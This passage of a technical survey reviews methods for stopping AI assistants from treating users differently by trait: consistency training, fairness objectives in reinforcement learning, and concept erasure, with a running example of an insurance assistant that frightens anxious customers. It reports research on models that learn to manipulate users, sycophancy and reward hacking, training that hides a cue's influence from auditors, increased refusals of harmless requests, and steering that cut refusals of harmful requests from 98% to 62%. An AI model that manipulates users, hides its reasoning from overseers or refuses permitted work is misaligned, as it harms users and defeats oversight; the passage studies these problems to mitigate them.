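where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. Irpan and colleagues added Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which ignores the answer and works on the activations *h*. It minimizes the average of

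‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²,

where *h*₀ comes from the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share.

Both versions made models less sycophantic. Google's Gemma 2 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 70.4% of questions before training, 80.0% after BCT and 82.4% after ACT, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0%, so it had less room to improve, and reached 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. But when Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks, Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test of such requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

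Consistency training assumes that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, training can make it consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods, including BCT and ACT, on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. An insurance assistant that frightens every user is already consistent, so this training wouldn't correct it.

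For a user's traits, it is also unclear which prompt is the clean one. A question can come without the words "I like answer A", but it can't come from someone with no level of anxiety. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, offer a method that does not need a clean prompt. The developer chooses a behaviour, and the model generates many answers to each prompt *x*. Let *p*ₓ be the share of those answers that show the behaviour, *p*_ref the target rate, and *T* equal 1 for an answer that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't. Each answer then earns the reward

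−(*p*ₓ − *p*_ref)(*T* − *p*ₓ).

Suppose the assistant mentions the hospital bill to 70% of anxious users and 30% of calm ones, and the target is the lower rate. An answer to an anxious user that mentions the bill gets a reward of −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, and one that leaves it out gets +0.28, so training pushes the rate down. If the target were instead the average rate of 50%, anxious users would hear about the bill less often and calm users more often. Both targets would make the treatment equal, so the developer has to decide how much fear is acceptable.

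Rate matching has another advantage for auditors. BCT trains on answers to clean prompts, which never mention the cue, so it discourages the model from mentioning the cue as well as from following it. Imran and colleagues found that when a cue still swayed the model after BCT, its responses acknowledged this less often. Rate matching mostly preserved these acknowledgments, though not in one of the two models when the cue was the kind used in training. If an assistant's written reasoning includes "this customer worries about health, so lead with the hospital bill", an auditor can catch it, but BCT might remove the mention of the customer's worry and leave the sales tactic.

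In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that matches attention patterns, which govern how much the network draws on each part of a prompt. All four made two small models less likely to follow a suggested answer. But correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount suggestions without learning when to follow them. A model trained this way to ignore remarks about a customer's health might also ignore the heart condition.

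The training's effect also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training prompt put the cue before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Using cues in several positions during BCT helped, although on one model it halved the benefit for cues at the front. Most of the errors that remained after training still passed through the same small set of components that had carried the cue to the answer before training. The models are much smaller than commercial ones and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not hold for a large assistant. But they show that a test using one phrasing in one position can overstate how well the training worked.

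### Why reinforcement learning widens the differences

Consistency training usually comes after a model has learned to answer helpfully. Demir and colleagues studied that earlier step. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, then trained it with reinforcement learning on prompts about people. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). For these experiments, they used only the pairs they had judged to deserve the same answer.

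The training method, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then subtracts the average score for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so each answer is judged only against other answers to the same prompt. The method doesn't compare the answers a woman gets with the answers a man gets.

That would be harmless if the reward model ignored race and gender. Demir and colleagues checked by giving it identical answers and changing only the prompt. It scored the same answer 0.243 points higher on average when the prompt said "white" and 0.236 points higher when it said "male". The size of the gain depended on which prompt the model had written the answer for:

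| Prompt for which the model wrote the answer | Extra score when the prompt says white or male |
|---|---|
| White | 0.331 |
| Black | 0.153 |
| Male | 0.379 |
| Female | 0.088 |

The reward model scores answers higher when the prompt is about men rather than women, but answers written for men gain 0.379 and answers written for women gain only 0.088. Half the difference, about 0.15, is a bonus that an answer receives for matching its own prompt. The corresponding bonus for race is about 0.09. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which cancels any gain that all answers to the prompt share. The matching bonus varies between those answers, so GRPO doesn't cancel it and the model learns to tailor its answers.

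In the earlier sales example, tailoring raised the model's reward because anxious customers responded differently to an alarming answer. Here it did so because of a quirk in the reward model, even though Demir and colleagues had judged that both people needed the same advice. A company that never trains on sales could therefore still end up with an assistant that treats people differently.

### Four ways to score a pair

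Demir and colleagues tried four objectives that connect the two prompts of a pair, *x* and *x*′.

*Response Matching* compares the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, given the same beginning of an answer. It penalizes any difference, even one that comes from a harmless change of name or pronoun.

*Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer twice, once with its original prompt and once with the demographic words in that prompt swapped, and averages the two scores. This lowers the score of an answer that does well for only one group. But an answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5, because its average is 6, so a large gap between groups can remain.

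*Reward Expectation Matching* compares average scores. If μ is the expected score of the model's answers to *x*, and μ′ the expected score of its answers to *x*′, it minimizes

½(μ − μ′)², where μ = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] and μ′ = E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)].

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues work out how much each one contributes to the gap. An answer to *x* receives its usual standardized reward minus

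α(*r̄*₋ᵢ − *r̄*′)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*₋ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's own score, *r̄*₋ᵢ the average score of the other answers to *x*, *r̄*′ the average for *x*′, and α a small constant. (Leaving the answer out of its own group's average keeps it from biasing the estimate of the gap.) Suppose the answers for men average 2 points more than those for women, and α is 0.1. An answer for a man that scores 1 point above the others in its group loses 0.2, and an answer for a woman that scores 1 point above the others in hers gains 0.2. The objective therefore closes the gap partly by holding back the better-served group, while the usual reward still pushes both groups' answers to improve.

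The weakness is that scores for different prompts need not share a scale. Developers train the reward model to rank answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 points to every answer for men would change none of those rankings. Yet it would change μ − μ′, and training would try to close a gap that isn't real. *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. If τ swaps the demographic words in an answer, it minimizes

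½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])².

The first term compares how well answers written for women and answers written for men score for a woman, after the pronouns are adjusted to fit. Any constant preference for a prompt now affects both averages equally and cancels.

### How the trained models behaved

Reinforcement learning without any of the four objectives made answers more helpful but less equal. Demir and colleagues measured equality in forced-choice tests, where a model picks from fixed options such as approving or refusing a loan, and in open-ended answers. Three language models judged whether each open-ended answer would keep the same substance, assumed ability and tone for the other group, and whether it commented needlessly on race or gender. Reinforcement learning without these objectives produced the widest gap between groups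 in the yes/no decisions and the lowest marks on all four criteria for open-ended answers.

Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but poorly on open-ended answers. When two people asked one of its models how to reach a long-term savings goal, it advised the white user to take an employer's pension match and pay off high-interest debt. It gave the black user neither piece of advice, suggested black-led banks and churches, and added that black people who save regularly reach their goals "70% faster than those who don't". Yet the model's next-word probabilities for the two prompts were very close on average.

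This is probably because training compares the two prompts after the same opening words of an answer, while in use each answer continues from its own earlier words. Once an answer mentions black-led banks, the rest of it can build on them. A forced-choice test ends after a word or so, before the answers can diverge. BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias, did not detect the problem at all. Even the model trained without any of the four objectives appeared less biased on BBQ than before training.

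The transformed version received the highest marks for open-ended answers, and its remaining failures were mostly needless comments and disclaimers rather than different advice. All four objectives kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Every method slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it, and Reward Expectation Matching ended with a much larger gap in yes/no decisions than the starting model had. The marks are also noisy, since the three judges agreed only modestly after correcting for chance, and each judge saw one answer at a time rather than the pair.

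A useful assistant must still respond to user attributes that are relevant to the answer. In another experiment, Demir and colleagues mixed in prompts for which race or gender should change the answer, and applied the new objectives only to pairs that should be treated equally. The model kept adapting where it should, and its open-ended answers were still more equal than those from ordinary training. However, the gap in yes/no decisions was as wide as with no remedy. An insurer could also exempt its sales pitch from this selective training by labelling users' anxiety as relevant to the pitch.

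### Whether blindness backfires

Some researchers object that a model that doesn't detect a sensitive attribute can't detect its own prejudice either. The main evidence comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The paper used 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes to compare Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

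Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%. But the share of implicit prompts on which the model matched "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. Judging by its activations, a smaller Llama 3 model tended to treat "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours after alignment. Sun and colleagues argue that this kept its safeguards against racism from activating.

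They then made the smaller model more aware of race, whereas most debiasing methods do the opposite. They trained it on 431 examples in which the prompt used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treated them as races. This cut the model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.4% and also reduced its explicit bias. A firewall that made a model unaware of anxiety might likewise keep it from recognizing that it was frightening an anxious person.

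Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one ambiguity in one family of models, so it is uncertain how far this goes beyond two ambiguous words. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time. A model that reads "black" as a colour may also be repeating old associations between darkness and danger, which is a different fault from prejudice against a person. Sun and colleagues count the match as biased because a reader could reasonably take it as racial.

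Other studies support part of the objection. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which compared seven kinds of task and nine kinds of bias, concludes that alignment redirects stereotyping without eliminating it. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), alignment reduces overt bias but appears to leave covert bias unchanged, and covert bias grows as models get larger. Blindness doesn't explain every case, though. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations and found that alignment made them rely more on these attributes, which helped women and black candidates and hurt disabled candidates.

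None of these studies trained a model on pairs to give equal answers, so they show that ordinary alignment doesn't produce invariance, but not that training for invariance backfires. The objection applies less to BCT and rate matching, which constrain what the model writes but leave it free to recognize the trait internally. ACT makes the activations themselves more alike, as would editing them to remove the trait, so both could cause the blindness that Sun and colleagues describe. A filter that removed every trace of anxiety would leave nothing to stereotype, but if it removed only the stated cue, the remaining phrasing might still sway the answer without being enough for the model to recognize the influence.

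### From demographics to personality and persuasion

Zhang et al. and Demir et al. vary demographic attributes and measure answer quality. Applying their methods to anxiety and persuasion would require new pairs, new evidence about reward models and a different measure of success.

The pairs may be the easiest part. *Position* (2026) treats a prompt as a chat history plus a question, (*b*, *q*), and suggests, but does not test, training on pairs (*b*, *q*) and (*b*′, *q*) that put the same question after different histories. A developer could attach the £40 question to an anxious user's month of chats and to a calm user's. Unlike Demir and colleagues' pairs, these don't depend on a single word that turns one person into the other. But the histories would also differ in relevant ways, and someone would have to remove or label those differences. For example, one user may have mentioned a heart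 condition. Such pairs also wouldn't cover anxiety that shows only in how the user words the question.

A user's traits can vary from one message to the next. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate 26 psychological characteristics of 1,667 Reddit users from three posts each, taken from different forums. About 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person and 26% was between people. The 74% includes measurement error, probably a good deal of it, because the study's two methods of extracting features hardly agreed on any single characteristic (the average correlation was 0.06). Still, a person can be anxious in one conversation and calm in the next, so a developer might pair two messages from the same person in different moods.

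Harry and colleagues also found that reward models scored identical answers differently depending on the user's psychological profile, and that different models favoured different profiles. They warn that these differences could carry over to any assistant trained on those scores. Demir and colleagues' analysis shows why they might not. If a reward model gives every answer to an anxious user 2 points less, GRPO cancels the difference. The assistant learns to tailor its answers only if the reward model favours different answers for anxious and calm users, so a developer would need to test several answers under each profile.

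In the same study, three language models gave nearly identical answers to users with very different psychological profiles. Harry and colleagues see this as a failure, because a good teacher would reassure a panicking student before explaining anything. The result is partly encouraging for a firewall, but the questions were general ones about values, and a model trained to sell might still treat those users differently.

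Measuring quality can miss persuasion altogether. An assistant that gives both customers the correct price and risk, but opens with the hospital bill for only one of them, would have no bias on Zhang and colleagues' accuracy tests. Demir and colleagues' marks for tone come closer, but their training objectives compare scores, and the result depends on what the score rewards. Suppose the score is sales, with the invented figures used earlier, in which a plain answer sells to 15% of both groups and an alarming one to 30% of anxious users but 10% of calm ones:

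| Policy | Average sales | Gap under Reward Expectation Matching | Gaps under the transformed version (anxious, calm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer to everyone | 15% | 0 points | 0 and 0 points |
| Alarming answer to everyone | 20% | 20 points | 0 and 0 points |
| Alarming answer to anxious users only | 22.5% | 15 points | 15 and 5 points |

The transformed version correctly penalizes only the last policy, which is the only one that treats the groups differently. A strong enough penalty would eliminate tailoring, and training would again produce a model that alarms everyone. The simpler objective would also penalize the last policy, but only because plain answers happen to sell equally well to both groups here. If anxious people bought more often even after a plain answer, the simpler objective would penalize treating the two groups alike.

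Training can target persuasion more directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to use equally favourable language, framing and persuasion across paired political prompts. Rewarding only balanced tone taught the model to hedge and refuse. Rewarding only helpfulness taught it to argue uncritically for whatever position the prompt asked for, which left the covert bias in place. Combining the two rewards prevented both problems. The paired prompts vary the political content rather than the user, so the method would need new pairs for an insurance assistant. If that assistant were trained only to sound equally calm with everyone, it might likewise learn to hedge, telling every customer that the answer depends on their circumstances and never saying whether the cover is worth £40.

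## Finding and erasing user traits inside a trained model

An engineer could look inside a trained model for its estimate of the user and delete it, instead of filtering the model's input or training on paired prompts to change its output. This would stop the insurance assistant from singling out anxious customers only if the engineer can find the estimate and the model can't rebuild it.

### Reading and changing the user model

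For each word of a conversation, every layer of the network computes a list of several thousand activations, written *h*. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, turns them into a probability that the user has some trait:

p = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers add a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + *Nv*, and check whether the answer changes.

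Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found and changed the internal representations of user traits in Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Their best probes identified the attribute in 94–98% of held-out conversations. They then steered the model's activations as it answered 30 questions per attribute, and for 93–100% of the questions GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which kind of user. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights before steering, but answered that no direct flights were available after being steered towards low socioeconomic status.

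The probes that read user attributes most accurately were less effective for steering than a second, slightly less accurate set. Steering succeeded on 80–93% of the questions with the most accurate probes' directions and on 93–100% with the second set's.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed 19 people the model's estimates of them and let them correct any errors. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Wrong estimates could still match the model's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The dashboard gives users some control over the estimates, which still shape the model's answers.

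Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extended this work to 13 attributes, including the user's emotional state and intent, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They define a model's belief about a user as the probabilities it gives to the answers of a multiple-choice question, such as whether the user is neutral, stressed or angry. Their method isolates these beliefs in four steps:

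1. The model processes a conversation and answers questions about the user, and the researchers record the probabilities.
2. A matrix *A* compresses the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*.
3. A second copy of the model gets the questions without the conversation. Another matrix, *B*, adds the 128 numbers to its activations.
4. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, until the second copy's probabilities match those of the first.

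The second copy never receives the conversation, so whatever it needs to match the first copy's beliefs has to pass through the 128 numbers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing those numbers changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time. Edits of the same size based on the raw activations did so 21% of the time, and random edits did so 13% of the time. Holmov and colleagues then gave the model harmful requests and shifted its estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign. Refusals of the same requests fell from 98% to 62%. Changing the estimated gender had about as little effect as a random edit. The decision to refuse therefore depends partly on the model's estimate of the user, even though it seems to depend only on the request.

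These results show that the model has something like a user model, but an engineer could not easily isolate it. On average, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed 37% of the model's answers about the others. The directions for intent, interaction style, trust in AI and tolerance of its errors nearly coincided (average cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means the same direction). If an engineer deleted the estimate of how trusting a customer is, which a seller could exploit, the model might also lose much of what it uses to recognize malicious users. The 128 numbers are enough to reproduce most of the beliefs, but the remaining activations may contain the same information.

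How well a probe detects a trait also depends on its training examples. Holmov and colleagues trained other probes on prompts that stated the attribute outright. The probes' F1 scores, averaged over the attribute's possible values, were 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. An eraser fitted to customers who write "I'm a nervous traveller" could likewise miss someone whose anxiety shows only over a month of chats.

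### Traits that a model represents but hardly uses

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a case in which changing a trait made little difference to a model's answers. Robbani asked Mistral-7B to predict how members of various groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18–29, would answer survey questions, and compared the predictions with real responses. At some places in the network, groups with similar opinions also had similar activations. Predictions from a probe on one attention head, a small component that draws information from earlier words, were 21–31% closer to the real responses than the model's own answers were.

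But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers towards the new group's by less than 2% of the model's total error. On one question, people aged 18–29 and those aged 50–64 actually differed by 11 percentage points, but the swap moved the prediction by only 1.7 points. The shift was also small in an instruction-tuned version of the model, at 3.9% of its error.

Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's. The clearest effect was for combinations of race and political ideology, which the network represented relatively poorly. For the groups it represented best, no effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An engineer who erases a trait where a probe detects it best might therefore leave intact the pathway that affects the answers.

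This is compatible with the steering experiments, which show what a network can do with a trait when researchers alter its internal representation of that trait. Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers might depend on the trait and changed the activations in ten layers. Holmov and colleagues tried several steering strengths and, in the test of beliefs, reported results for the most effective one. Robbani's swap shows how much the trait affects answers in ordinary use, at least for survey questions with a stated identity. The copying experiments used only one model and changed one layer at a time, so they could miss the effect of a trait that several layers carry. Further training on sales could also teach a model to use a trait that it previously represented but hardly used.

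### Training against an adversary

Concept erasure tries to make a trait unreadable to a given class of classifier. One early approach trained a network against an opponent. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), an encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, from which one classifier predicted something harmless, such as whether the tweet was happy or sad. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. Training adjusted the encoder to minimize

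(error on the harmless task) − (error of the adversary),

so the encoder improved by making the adversary worse.

It seemed to work, since the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets:

| Trait and task | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|
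| Race, happy or sad | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, whether the tweet mentions another user | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, whether the tweet mentions another user | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, whether the tweet mentions another user | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training had removed very little information about gender and age. In the first task, the new classifier's accuracy on race rose to 59.7% on tweets the encoder had not seen, probably because the encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary, much as jointly trained components can learn a private code. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed the trait completely.

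Race was easier to identify when the training data was lopsided. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, a classifier could identify race 73.5% of the time with no attempt to remove that information, up from 64.5% with balanced training data. Elazar and Goldberg tested the classifier on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting happiness. An insurance assistant's training data would probably be lopsided too, because anxious people ask about insurance more often.

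### Removing directions

Iterative nullspace projection edits the activations of a finished network. An engineer trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations,

*h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

and repeats the process until no new probe does better than chance. Each round also deletes anything else that lies along that direction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used this method to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, a small language model. After 20 rounds they had removed 360 of its 768 dimensions, and a probe still beat guessing.

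They also proved exactly when a linear probe must fail. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activations of the groups are equal:

E[*h* | *T* = anxious] = E[*h* | *T* = calm].

"Beat" here means having a lower expected loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, as the usual training objectives for probes are. One direction of the proof is short. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activations. Because the loss is convex, giving everyone in a group that average score can't increase the expected loss. If the two groups have the same average activations, everyone then gets the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

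LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalizes the averages:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − E[*h*]).

*W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part correlated with the trait, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a trait with two values, LEACE removes one dimension. For parts of speech, it removed 17, while iterative projection removed 360.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing gender from a model's activations on short biographies, then predicting each person's profession. Linear probes could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy on profession dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The difference in how reliably the classifier recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds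 of the improvement.

### Equal averages can hide a trait

Suppose one activation, *x*, is 1 when a message is about health and −1 when it is about football. Another, *y*, is 1 when the message sounds urgent and −1 when it sounds casual. The anxious users write urgently about health and casually about football, and the calm users do the reverse:

| User | *x* | *y* | *xy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 1 | 1 | 1 |
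| Anxious | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Calm | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Calm | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. No straight line separates them, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone a 50% chance of being anxious. But the product *xy* identifies every user correctly. Even the straight-line rule "anxious if *x* + *y* is above 1" beats chance, getting three of the four right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a count of correct answers is not a convex loss.

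A neural network doesn't have to multiply to recover the trait. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example,

ReLU(*x* + *y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*) = |*x* + *y*|,

which is 2 for the anxious users and 0 for the calm ones. Two units in the next layer are therefore enough to turn a trait that linear probes can't read into one that they read perfectly.

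Real activations behave similarly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random face with the attribute above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54–0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86–0.90.

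### Erasing against nonlinear classifiers

Several recent methods try to make the whole distribution of activations independent of the trait. Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does this by matching the distributions for the different groups. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested older methods on BERT models tuned for particular tasks. After the best of these methods was applied, nonlinear classifiers still identified gender or race 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, repeatedly reduces HSIC, a measure that, with suitable settings, is zero only if two variables are independent. It brought the best of these classifiers close to chance.

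Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, lost less of the useful information. They train an encoder to produce an erased version *z* of the activations, and a decoder *d* to rebuild the original from *z* and the trait, by minimizing

‖*h* − *d*(*z*, *T*)‖² + λ HSIC(*z*, *T*).

The first term preserves information and the second penalizes any trace of the trait. The decoder receives the trait separately, so *z* doesn't need to contain it. On biographies processed by BERT, classifiers given the erased version identified gender roughly 56% of the time, about chance, and profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% with profession labels. With activations from Llama, Simai and colleagues kept 81% accuracy on profession, but classifiers still identified gender 63% of the time.

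Belrose and colleagues conjectured that erasing a trait against every possible nonlinear classifier, while preserving other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the trait in encrypted form. The newer results don't refute this, because accuracy near chance shows only that the classifiers the researchers tried failed. Simai and colleagues prove that their method works under ideal conditions, but these include the trait being independent of everything else the activations represent. The erasure tests also covered only gender and race, and they used one fixed set of activations per text, whereas an assistant keeps processing the conversation after the edit.

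### When the trait predicts the request

Anxiety and the request are not independent in the earlier example, where 80% of anxious users and 20% of calm ones ask about insurance and the rest ask about travel. Suppose one score computed from the activations is 1 for an insurance question and 0 for a travel question, whoever asks. Its average is then 0.8 for anxious users and 0.2 for calm ones, so a linear probe can use it to guess who is anxious. To equalize the averages while keeping a gap of 1 between the two requests, an eraser has to lower anxious users' scores by 0.6 relative to calm users':

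| Users | Insurance question | Travel question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, before erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Calm, before erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Anxious, after erasure | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Calm, after erasure | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Before erasure, this score was the same for everyone who asked about insurance. Afterwards it separates the anxious customers from the calm ones, so the assistant could use it to frighten only the anxious. He and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the trait and the task are correlated and the activations keep a linear signal about the task. Under those conditions, if people with and without the trait have the same average activations overall, their averages still differ within at least one kind of request.

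One test used chest X-rays that a hospital might share, in processed form, for diagnosing collapsed lungs. The trait to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After LEACE, a classifier given the diagnosis still scored 0.771 at picking out patients with tubes among those with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages separately for each diagnosis. In an assistant, this would make anxious and calm users look alike whenever they ask the same thing, which comes closer to independence given the request. On the X-rays, it reduced the harm to linear diagnosis from 0.176 points to 0.042, but the classifier still picked out patients with tubes almost as well, at 0.767. The method also needs labelled examples of both groups for every kind of request, and an assistant's users can ask about almost anything.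 Even in the X-ray data, patients with a tube but no collapsed lung were so rare that He and colleagues had only about 100 to fit that part of the eraser.

### Why an erased trait can return

The case against using erasure as a firewall rests on three premises:

1. A network represents a trait in several places and forms, so removing one leaves others.
2. Later layers can compute the trait again from the conversation.
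3. The features that reveal the trait also help the model understand the request, so an engineer can't remove all of them.

If all three hold, any eraser that leaves the assistant useful also leaves it able to recover the trait.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Iterative projection needed many rounds, which suggests redundancy, but LEACE removed the same linear information with far fewer dimensions, so the method accounts for many of those rounds. In Robbani's experiments, which are more informative, copying all 32 attention heads in one layer could move the answers towards another group's, but copying only the head that represented the groups most accurately never did.

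The second premise is plausible because, at each layer of a language model, the activations for the latest word can draw on those for every earlier word. If an engineer removes anxiety only from the activations for the last word, the next layer can pick it up again from the customer's earlier remark about collapsing abroad. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to the input of every layer, fitting the erasers in order because each edit changes what the later layers receive. But a layer could still compute something like |*x* + *y*| internally and use it before the next eraser acts.

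When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random dimensions had no such effect. This increase suggests that the later layers did not easily rebuild the information. A trained network can recover an erased trait only with computations it has already learned. Further training could add the missing ones, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained with the erasers in place would learn to encode the trait nonlinearly.

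On the third premise, He and colleagues prove that hiding a trait conflicts with preserving performance on a task correlated with it, but the size of the conflict varies. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to help erase gender from the activations of DeepSeek, a larger model than BERT, accuracy on profession fell only slightly. Some of the overlap between trait and task may therefore come from how a particular model represents them. The overlap is unlikely to vanish for anxiety, since the remark about collapsing abroad may also be a question about the cover.

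The argument is therefore strongest against erasing a trait and then continuing to train the model on sales, and weaker against fitting erasers to a finished model that gets no further training, especially since the model may never use the remaining traces of the trait. Even then, the company would need examples of anxious and calm users to fit the eraser, which means building the kind of trait detector the firewall is meant to make unnecessary.

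### Confining a trait during training

Another way is to control where a network learns something in the first place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the training updates. When the network processes an example, all its parts work as usual. When training then adjusts the weights, a mask *m* determines which activations *a* pass the correction back. In code, they replace each activation with

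*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*).

This always equals *a*, but "stop" blocks corrections. The example can change the weights behind that activation when *m* = 1, but not by that route when *m* = 0.

In their simplest test, the researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They sent the training updates for digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and those for 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture every time.

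They then trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, whenever the next word was "California", allowed corrections through only one activation in each of layers 6 to 18. Adding to that activation later made the model write about California. The words most closely associated with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It would be useful for a trait like anxiety, because nobody could label every sentence that reveals it.

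An ability is easier to remove when it is confined to one part of a model. Cloud and colleagues added extra units to a small model and trained it so that what it learned from certain words in stories about trees and forests went mainly into those units. They then deleted the units. When only some of those stories were labelled, this removed the ability better than any method they compared it with, including retraining without the labelled stories. In a simple game, they also separated the parts of a network responsible for two different goals, using labels on 1% of the data.

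None of these experiments involved user traits. A developer could adapt the method by routing what a model learns from anxious people's messages into one region, keeping that region on when someone asks about palpitations, and switching it off when the assistant describes insurance. This would address the first two premises more directly than erasure does, because the rest of the network would be less likely to learn the trait or how to compute it.

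The trait would still overlap with the request. Just as the California activation absorbed Oregon, a region for anxiety might absorb facts about heart disease or hospital costs that a customer needs to judge the cover. Signs of anxiety are also far more common in ordinary writing than the word "California", so the rest of the network could still learn to recognize them from unlabelled text. The developer would have to build in the separation during the model's original training, and further training on sales could undo it because anxious customers' messages would still differ from those of calm customers.

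## Removing the incentive to exploit or change the user

A model can learn to exploit its users' traits even if nobody builds a component to profile them. This can happen whenever some users reward harmful answers during training and others don't. Input filters and concept erasure leave that reward in place. Several researchers have therefore proposed changing the reward so that a system has no incentive to change its users.

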